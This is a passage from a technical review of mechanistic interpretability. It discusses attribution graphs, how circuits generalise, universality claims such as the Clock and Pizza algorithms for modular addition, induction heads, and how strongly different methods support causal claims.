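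They then tested the graph in the original model by setting groups of latents to negative values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

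The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because it produced a specific new answer that the graph predicted. The researchers had also chosen the groups before measuring the effects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a graph primarily explains the replacement model, and explains the original only if the replacement is faithful to it. The interventions reduce this worry because they change the original model, but they test only coarse predictions. In *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers usually changed several latents at once, kept attention frozen, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. When they compared the corrected replacement with the original more systematically, a change had similar effects in both one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

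Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures follow from the method's design. When Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier but not why the model attended to it, because the method freezes the attention weights. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

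### Later single-prompt methods

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of latents. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) finds circuits without a replacement model. For each attention weight in a run, the method splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components along the directions that the head's QK matrix reads. It then removes the most influential contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed contributions become edges of the circuit.

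For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the circuit contains a layer 17 MLP that causes head 18.5 to attend to "Dallas" and bring "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The method doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce that signal, so it omits roughly the part of the computation that the original attribution graphs cover.

Researchers also disagree about which replacement to use. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders much better than neurons, but their neuron baseline only set weak activations to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstructing each MLP's output from replacing the model as a whole. In its tests, transcoders' reconstruction errors were within the range of the sparsified neurons' errors, but the complete replacement model built from transcoders made predictions much further from the original model's.

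Other work makes the graphs easier to produce and read. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs, and *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and describes nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. It reports a test with a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each written to depend on one paragraph. For every question, the relevant paragraph had a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral question. This test has a known right answer, which few tests of these graphs have, but its prompt was artificial.

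### Where a class begins and ends

Researchers often define a class by a template, which fixes the wording and leaves slots for names or objects. This makes it clear which inputs belong to the class, but the result may depend on the exact wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this on models that rate sentences, for instance by changing "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". For one model and task, the circuits found with the original and changed wording shared 74.9% of their edges. Circuits from two halves of the original data shared 65% to 70%, and random circuits shared less than 5%. Rewording therefore changed the circuit no more than drawing new data did, which is a good reason to extend a claim about the circuit to similar rewordings.

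A behaviour, such as naming the person who receives something, is a broader class with a vaguer boundary. The model chose the wrong name on 640 of the 60,000 Mary and John prompts in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, so even the claim that it performs the task isn't true of every prompt. Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, which is reasonable for explaining success, but the resulting circuits can't show what goes wrong on the others.

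A class can also be a sample of ordinary text, and the choice of text then affects every score. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that one replacement model matched its original on 98.7% of prompts drawn from the narrow tasks under study. The 50% match in *Circuit Tracing* was measured on varied text that excluded easy predictions. The models and transcoders also differ, so the two figures do not show which replacement is better.

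Researchers can occasionally test every example in a class. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each latent's activation for every pair. Some latents responded to one number, some to a combination such as a final 6 plus a final 9, and some to a property of the sum. The researchers had concluded from examples of ordinary text that one latent represented any sum ending in 5. The complete plot showed that it represented "6 plus 9", at least for additions in this format.

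### The Mary and John circuit on new prompts

Wang and colleagues found their circuit on prompts in which only the wrong name occurs twice. By their account, the model detects the repeated name and avoids it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this strategy should fail because "Mary" is repeated too, for instance with "Mary was happy" added after the trip to the store. They used 200 prompts of each type and divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, so a perfect match would be 1.

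| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how researchers run a circuit alone. They replace the output of everything outside the circuit with averages. This circuit includes the duplicate-token heads only at the second "John", so their output at the second "Mary" is replaced, which erases the information that "Mary" was repeated too. The circuit then has only one repeated name to suppress, and that name is always the wrong answer. Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but strongly favours "John" in the circuit.

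Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with ten additional edges when "Mary" occurs twice and twenty when it occurs three times. These edges let the heads register the repetitions of "Mary", and they brought the ratio to between 0.75 and 0.8. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads and the original edges do generalise, since all of them reappear in the new circuits. But the original edges are not enough for the new prompts, and the account of the algorithm does not apply to those prompts. The original circuit scored highly on the new prompts because of the ablation, so we can learn little about the model from those scores.

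The researchers also have to explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the new circuit did better when "Mary" came before "John", and the overall logit difference was roughly the average of the differences for the two orders. An early head, 2.2, seems to favour whichever name comes first, but they left the full explanation to later work.

Averages can hide similar differences in steering, where researchers add a direction to the activations to push a model towards some behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues (2024) as an example of a direction that a probe reads accurately but does not reliably change behaviour. If a steering vector raises the score for polite answers by 2 on three quarters of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gain is 1.25, but steering on a single prompt still has a one in four chance of making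 the model less polite.

### Combining single examples

A researcher can trace many prompts separately and then look for what the results share. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this for several phrasings of the same fact. If $\Phi(p)$ is a latent's score on phrasing $p$, its combined score over $m$ phrasings is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Suppose one latent scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the others. Both have an ordinary average of 1. With $\rho = 1/2$, the first still scores 1 and the second drops to 0.25. With $\rho = 2$, the first still scores 1 and the second rises to 2. The lower setting therefore favors latents that recur across phrasings, and the higher one favors latents that score very high on some phrasing. The method also discards latents whose activity moves in opposite directions on different phrasings.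 This reduces noise, but it would also discard a latent with two real and opposite roles. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, similarly notes that adding up a latent's effects over positions makes it seem unimportant if it helps at one position and hurts at another.

Latents can recur across a class of examples to different degrees. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what makes a probe detect concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed at the edges, but the latents that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. This supports the claim that the graphs share a core on average. But if a random latent appears in 2% of graphs, one that appears 21 times as often is still in only 42% of them.

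The order of the quantifiers also matters. It can be true that on every prompt some latent promotes a given word, but false that a single latent promotes it on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Researchers often get around this by treating related latents as one group, but then the class claim is about a group whose members change from prompt to prompt, and it depends on who did the grouping.

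Choosing the clearest examples weakens the inference further. Suppose a researcher traces 100 prompts, can read 25 of the graphs, and finds an intermediate step in 20 of those. The step appears in 80% of the readable graphs, but it could occur in anywhere from 20% to 95% of all 100 prompts, because the other 75 could all lack it or all involve it. The readable prompts are also unlikely to be typical. Graphs are easiest to read where attention plays a minor role and the dictionary has suitable latents, so mechanisms that depend on attention will be underrepresented.

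Lindsey and colleagues call their cases a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, for which one good example is enough. They found signs that the model plans its rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked latents for the planned words, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model plans.

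### One head on two halves of a template

Suppose removing head 9.9, one of the name movers, lowers the logit difference by exactly 2 on every prompt of the Mary and John type. Then all three forms of the claim that the head matters are true, and the spread of the effect across prompts is zero. The head could still perform different computations on different prompts.

Franco and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2 small. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. The circuits fell into two groups according to whether the right name came first or second, while other differences in wording had no clear influence. When they compared a representative circuit from each group, the signals that head 9.9 received at the final "to" pointed in roughly opposite directions in the two circuits. When the right name came second, four earlier heads marked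 it as the second item in a pair, which head 9.9 used to find it. When the right name came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about parallel structure.

Averaging the incoming signals over the whole template could hide this. If the signal is $(1, 0.2)$ on one half and $(-1, 0.2)$ on the other, the average is $(0, 0.2)$ because the larger component cancels out.

Franco and colleagues conclude that the two halves use distinct mechanisms. The behavior of the head itself could be explained more simply by a single variable with two values, "first" and "second", that the head always uses in the same way, since we would expect opposite signals from such a variable too. Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since reversing the position signal made the model prefer the wrong name. The marks from the four earlier heads are harder to explain this way, because the circuit for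 the other half has no direct counterpart. The descriptions of the signals also come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

The best-supported entry for head 9.9 therefore applies "it copies the name it attends to" to the whole template and "it finds the name by its place as the second item" to only one half. Where to divide the template depends on the model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the same task fell into smaller groups according to the prompts' wording, so dividing the template by name order would miss the main differences.

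## Universal claims

Splitting the template narrowed the claim about head 9.9. Universal claims are broader, and researchers use "universal" to mean three different things.

| The claim covers | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input to one model | This network adds by rotating a circle, whatever the numbers are. | One pair of numbers that it adds another way |
| Every training run of one design | Any network of this design that learns to add does it by rotation. | One run that learns another method |
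| Models of different sizes and designs | Any network that learns to add does it by rotation. | One model of any kind that uses another method |

Evidence that one network uses a method on every input doesn't show that a network trained from another random seed uses it too, because the second network may use a different method just as consistently. Researchers also weaken universal claims to "most runs" or "on average". One counterexample can't refute these weaker claims, so a paper has to report a rate.

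Claims about several models also differ in what the models are supposed to share. Barez and colleagues call it weak universality when models converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality when their internal representations converge too. They consider the weak form better supported.

### A network that adds on a circle

A claim about every input is easiest to check when the network can be run on all of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113 (addition modulo 113). The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It memorised these first and learned to answer the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed generalisation known as grokking.

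The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ becomes the angle $\theta = w_k a$, and $b$ becomes $\varphi = w_k b$. The embedding supplies the cosine and sine of each angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine them into the cosine of the sum:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi,$$

with a similar identity for the sine. The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

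$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are positive weights. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

A 12-hour clock shows why the network needs several frequencies. On this clock, $8 + 6$ is 2. With $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, so the answer 2 scores $\cos 0^\circ = 1$ and its neighbour 3 scores only slightly less, $\cos 30^\circ = 0.87$. With $k = 5$, each hour is 150 degrees and the neighbour scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

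Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by reading the weights and activations. The embedding had noticeable weight at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. With five fitted coefficients, the formula for the logits explained 95% of their variance over all input pairs and candidate answers.

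They then tested the account by ablation. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits hurt performance considerably, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

The evidence here is about as strong as evidence for a universal claim gets, because the tests cover every pair of numbers. The account still leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Removing the part of the network outside the account improves performance, so that part also affects the output. The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that the network gets its answers by rotation than for the claim that it does nothing else.

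### Proofs instead of samples

Most models have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model's mechanism could replace testing every input. Their transformers have one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to.

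A computer can check all 16.8 million possible inputs, and the models are right on 99.92% of them. The aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation. One proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, to certify (5, 9, 40, 12), it checks sequences made of 40, 12 and either 5 or 9. This is enough because attention forms a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 9s can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does alone.

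| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation omits 100 small effects of size 0.01 each. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the head's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger models.

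These theorems concern a model's accuracy, not its mechanism. Checking every input gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of the mechanism. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because a short proof succeeds only if the simplifications it relies on are nearly true of the model. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the simplification more closely.

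In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every small change to the pixels of three images of the same kind. The proof therefore covers infinitely many inputs. They join the network to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is set to zero, feed both the same image, and use a verification program to bound the largest possible difference between the two outputs. For comparison, they also search for circuits in the usual way, testing only the three images.

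| Task | Units in the network | Largest change per pixel | Usual circuits that pass | Average size, usual | Average size, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Steering an aircraft on the ground | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 |

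Most of the usual circuits fail, although adding a few units is often enough to obtain a guarantee. This is a strong reason to doubt circuits tested only on samples. The guarantee is very limited, however. For the digits, it allows the logit of the right class to differ by 2. Finding one circuit also took about ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second. When Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes of 0.05, the guaranteed circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they explained very little.

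They can also guarantee that a circuit has no superfluous parts. A search that removes one part at a time can stop too early. For example, a network might output $x_2$ by combining $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ with XOR. Removing any one part gives wrong answers, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a correct circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search can't stop too early if adding parts to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they give conditions that guarantee this property.

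### One head on ordinary text

No one has proved anything comparable about a language model's behaviour on all text. The closest work is *Copy Suppression* (2023), a thorough study of one head on a broad sample of text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the Mary and John circuit, and proposed that its main job on all kinds of text is copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which helps the model continue with "war".

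To measure how much of the head this describes, they removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $D_{\text{kept}}$, with the change from replacing the whole output by its average, $D_{\text{removed}}$. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is a high figure for a single short description, and it shows that the head's behaviour with names is a special case of a more general behaviour. The result is still a class claim by the definitions used here, because the figure is an average over a sample of web text. The other 23% might be a second function, or copy suppression that the test's simplified version did not capture.

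### Another way to add

Not every network that learns modular addition uses rotation, although Nanda and colleagues obtained broadly similar results when they varied the number of layers, the modulus and the amount of training data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the Clock. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and fixed the attention weights at a constant in some of them. The networks with constant attention weights used a different method, the Pizza.

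Both methods start by placing the numbers on circles. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find out which line it is on. This requires absolute values, which a ReLU layer can easily compute, whereas the Clock has to multiply. The logits of the two methods differ by one factor:

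$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On the 12-hour clock, the factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but it is 0 for 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where all the lines meet, so the Pizza algorithm can't determine the sum from it. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, on which different pairs lie opposite each other.

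The factor makes the two methods easy to distinguish. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, they saw a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks seemed to use both.

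The Clock and the Pizza mostly appeared in different designs, so the result is stronger evidence against the claim about all designs than against the claim about every run of one design. Networks can also learn algorithms other than these two. By a strict measure of circularity, only 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, and no more than 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

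### Rescuing universality by abstraction

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

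A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use approximate groups instead. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of sums that are close together when the numbers are arranged around that frequency's circle. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap. They prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a reasonable margin.

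One objection is that any two algorithms look the same if the description is vague enough. For example, "it computes the remainder" is true of every successful network and describes no mechanism. The objection is partly answered here because the abstract algorithm implies predictions that could have failed. The first-layer neurons of Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs did follow simple waves, and replacing them with exact waves usually left accuracy intact. The number of frequencies also grew roughly as $\log n$.

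One exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which uses about $n/2$ frequencies. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer changes this. Universality holds only at the level of the template, which would not help a researcher decide which operation to look for in the attention layer of a new network.

A related dispute concerns other mathematical groups, such as the reorderings of a list, where "adding" two reorderings means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the rotation algorithm by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. The paper found mixed evidence for universality. Its networks seemed to draw on one family of solutions, but they learned different members of that family from run to run. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues (2024)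 examined networks trained under identical conditions and instead found circuits based on subsets called cosets.

This finding, which McCracken and colleagues treat as a refutation, refutes the proposed algorithm but not the idea that all the networks use the same one. If every run learns coset circuits, the task has a universal solution that the earlier team described wrongly. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for all groups, but they have tested only modular addition themselves, and the cases between it and reorderings remain open.

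### Neurons that recur across seeds

Researchers can compare training runs of language models without knowing what algorithm the models learned. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models over 100 million tokens. The models differed only in their random seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and those that did tended to have clear meanings.

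It would be wrong to conclude that the models share only 1% to 5% of their features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, explain why. Suppose a neuron in one model represents a single feature, and the best match in another model mixes that feature equally with two unrelated ones. The correlation between the two neurons is then only

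$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58,$$

even if both models represent all three features perfectly.

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks with 32 neurons for 64 features. Both networks in a pair represented nearly all the features, yet almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network that combined features in a similar way. Matching sparse autoencoder latents instead of neurons raised the similarity sharply, though in image networks the gain appeared mainly in the deep layers. A low match between neurons is therefore good evidence against universal neurons but weak evidence against universal features. Latents also vary somewhat with the autoencoder's random seed, so they are not a neutral standard either.

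### Different tasks, sizes and designs

Researchers have found the rotation algorithm in some unexpected networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds it in an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds it in transformers that multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers saw no simple pattern in such transformers because they looked for frequencies that suit addition.

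The network can multiply by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so $2 = 3^2$, $6 = 3^3$ and $5 = 3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, the network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get $3^5$, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Reordering the numbers by exponent makes the pattern as clean as it is for addition. Two networks can therefore look different just because the analyst chose the wrong coordinates for one of them.

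In language models, the most direct test is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits for several simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the kinds of attention heads behind them appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Hu, Jiang and colleagues cite this as an example of an explanation that is stable at the level of the algorithm but not at the level of components.

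That supports weak universality for simple tasks within one family of models. The evidence is less consistent across families, since Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M divide even the Mary and John task differently.

### Do representations converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader claim, suggesting that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared how vision models and language models measure the distance between items, such as pictures and their captions, and found that these distances were more alike in larger models.

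In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the trend comes from the measurement. Similarity scores between unrelated representations depend on their width. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours deep models. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If the scores were independent noise, the best would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average in the first case and about 3.5 in the second.

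Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by working out the scores expected by chance. After the correction, the growth in global similarity, which takes all distances into account, largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. They see this as refining Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

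Two papers from autumn 2026 question how to interpret that contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare. For example, if B and C lie at distances 1 and 2 from A in one model, and at distances 1 and 10 in another, B is A's nearest neighbour in both models although the distances disagree. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend, so global convergence is still an open question.

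Even firm evidence that models share representations would not settle whether they share mechanisms. The Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms that neural networks learn for modular addition, place numbers on the same kind of circle but compute with them differently. Similar representations are a reason to try one model's explanation on another, but researchers still have to test whether it holds there.

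### Induction heads and in-context learning

Claims about induction heads widened faster than the evidence for them. Elhage and colleagues (2021) described these heads in two-layer models without MLPs and could read the mechanism from the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, and the paper measured it as the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th.

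Olsson and colleagues' main evidence was timing. Early in training, induction heads formed within a short window, and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same window. Models with only one layer, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed no jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models without MLPs, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mostly correlational.

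Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the wide claim by ablating attention heads in 12 language models. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. On prompts with a few worked examples, performance depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models.

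Olsson and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, while Yin and Steinhardt's main result concerns accuracy on demonstrated tasks. Induction heads could matter a great deal for loss, since ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, but still contribute little to a task such as finding opposites.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change their role later in training. If induction heads are an early stage of function vector heads, in-context learning should improve once induction heads form, even if other heads contribute most to it in the finished model. That would explain why the timing looked so convincing. The claim that induction heads occur in many transformers still holds, but the claim that they are the main source of in-context learning must now be limited to particular models and a particular measure.

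## Which methods support which claims

The claim about induction heads went beyond its evidence, both in scope and in the kind of method used to support it. A study can have one of these problems without the other, so the table pairs each kind of method with each scope.

| Method | Scope | What it can establish | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Single example | What a unit did on this input | In a text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory" to "a" | Whether the output depends on it |
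| Observational | Class | That a property is readable from the activations on such inputs | Ravichander and colleagues' probe read tense with 82.8% accuracy | Whether the model uses the property |
| Observational | Universal | What the weights imply for any input, where the computation is simple enough to read | Elhage and colleagues read how induction heads match and copy tokens from a two-layer model's weights | Effects that pass through many nonlinear steps |
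| Causal | Single example | That one replacement changes this output | Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" for "California" and got "Sacramento" | Whether other prompts behave the same way |
| Causal | Class | The average effect over a distribution | Wang and colleagues ran their 26 heads on Mary and John prompts | The spread behind the average, and other circuits that would pass |
| Causal | Universal | The effect on every input, if researchers can run them all or prove a bound | Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from a network that adds modulo 113 | Whether other training runs learn the same method |
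| Decompositional | Single example | That a few latents add up to nearly this activation | At the word "called", Gurnee and colleagues found two active latents for the character count | Whether another dictionary would give the same latents |
| Decompositional | Class | Which latents describe the activations on a body of text, and how often they recur | In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the others | What each latent does to the output |
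| Decompositional | Universal | That only one efficient dictionary fits, under stated assumptions | Peng and colleagues' theorem | Evidence that real activations satisfy the assumptions |

A decompositional result can support a causal claim if researchers then intervene on the components it identifies. Lindsey and colleagues first obtained latents from a dictionary and then intervened on them, so the result of their swap depends on both the dictionary and the intervention.

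### What the unit changes

Suppose a researcher removes a unit on 1,000 prompts and the logit difference falls by 2 on each. If the unit is a neuron, it is certainly part of the model, but it may do something unrelated on other texts. If it is a head, the researcher can't tell from this result whether the effect comes from where the head reads or what it writes. If it is a latent, the researcher also has to check that the model itself uses the removed direction and that a second dictionary contains a similar latent.

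Claims about layers need the most care, because patching the whole residual stream at every position always gives a perfect causal score. The result is informative when the researcher patches only one sublayer's output or one position.

The checks a circuit needs depend on its nodes. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit built from cross-layer transcoder latents also needs a test of the transcoder's fidelity, while a circuit of heads and MLPs needs an explanation of what each node does.

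### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a model that refuses some requests. Let $h$ be an activation, $\tilde h$ a replacement for it, and $y$ whether the model refuses.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
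| Association | Does $h$ help to predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \ne p(y)$? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does forcing $h$ to $\tilde h$ change how often the model refuses? | Changing this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will stop new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | On prompt $x_0$, where a jailbreak worked, would the model have refused if $h$ had been $\tilde h$? | The change would have caused refusal in this run. | The same change works on other prompts. |

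Evidence for a weaker claim does not by itself support a stronger one. For example, a probe can accurately decode information from a model's activations even if the model does not use that information.

Evidence from the right rung is still not enough to support a claim if it fits several explanations. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap. They propose naming the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, and checking which explanations the data cannot distinguish. Circuit studies often have this gap because different subgraphs can pass the same intervention tests.

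The ladder ranks claims by strength, not by scope. "Removing this head lowers the logit difference by 1 on average over 100,000 prompts" is on the second rung and covers a large class of prompts. "On this prompt, the model would have answered 'John' without this head" is on the top rung and covers one run. Either claim can be true while the other is false. A researcher who establishes a top-rung claim about one prompt therefore still has to show that it generalises.

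### Running the same prompt twice

A drug trial illustrates Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable. If half the patients who take the drug recover, and half of those who don't take it also recover, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and harm every patient who would have recovered. No patient is in both groups, so the trial can't distinguish these cases.

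A network can serve as its own control, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change. Saphra and Wiegreffe likewise point out that researchers can study networks more rigorously than brains because they can intervene on networks.

Joshi and colleagues object that ordinary patching performs only the second of the three steps in Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, because it lacks a structural model of how the variables depend on each other. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one for "The Colosseum is in". The first step infers the hidden background factors behind the original run, the second changes the activation, and the third works out the result with those factors held fixed.

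This seems too strict for a deterministic run. The prompt and the weights fix every activation, so there are no hidden factors to infer, and the network itself can serve as the structural model. Joshi and colleagues are also not entirely consistent here. In the rules for their audit of published papers, they count patching on a specific prompt as counterfactual evidence, but they also list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

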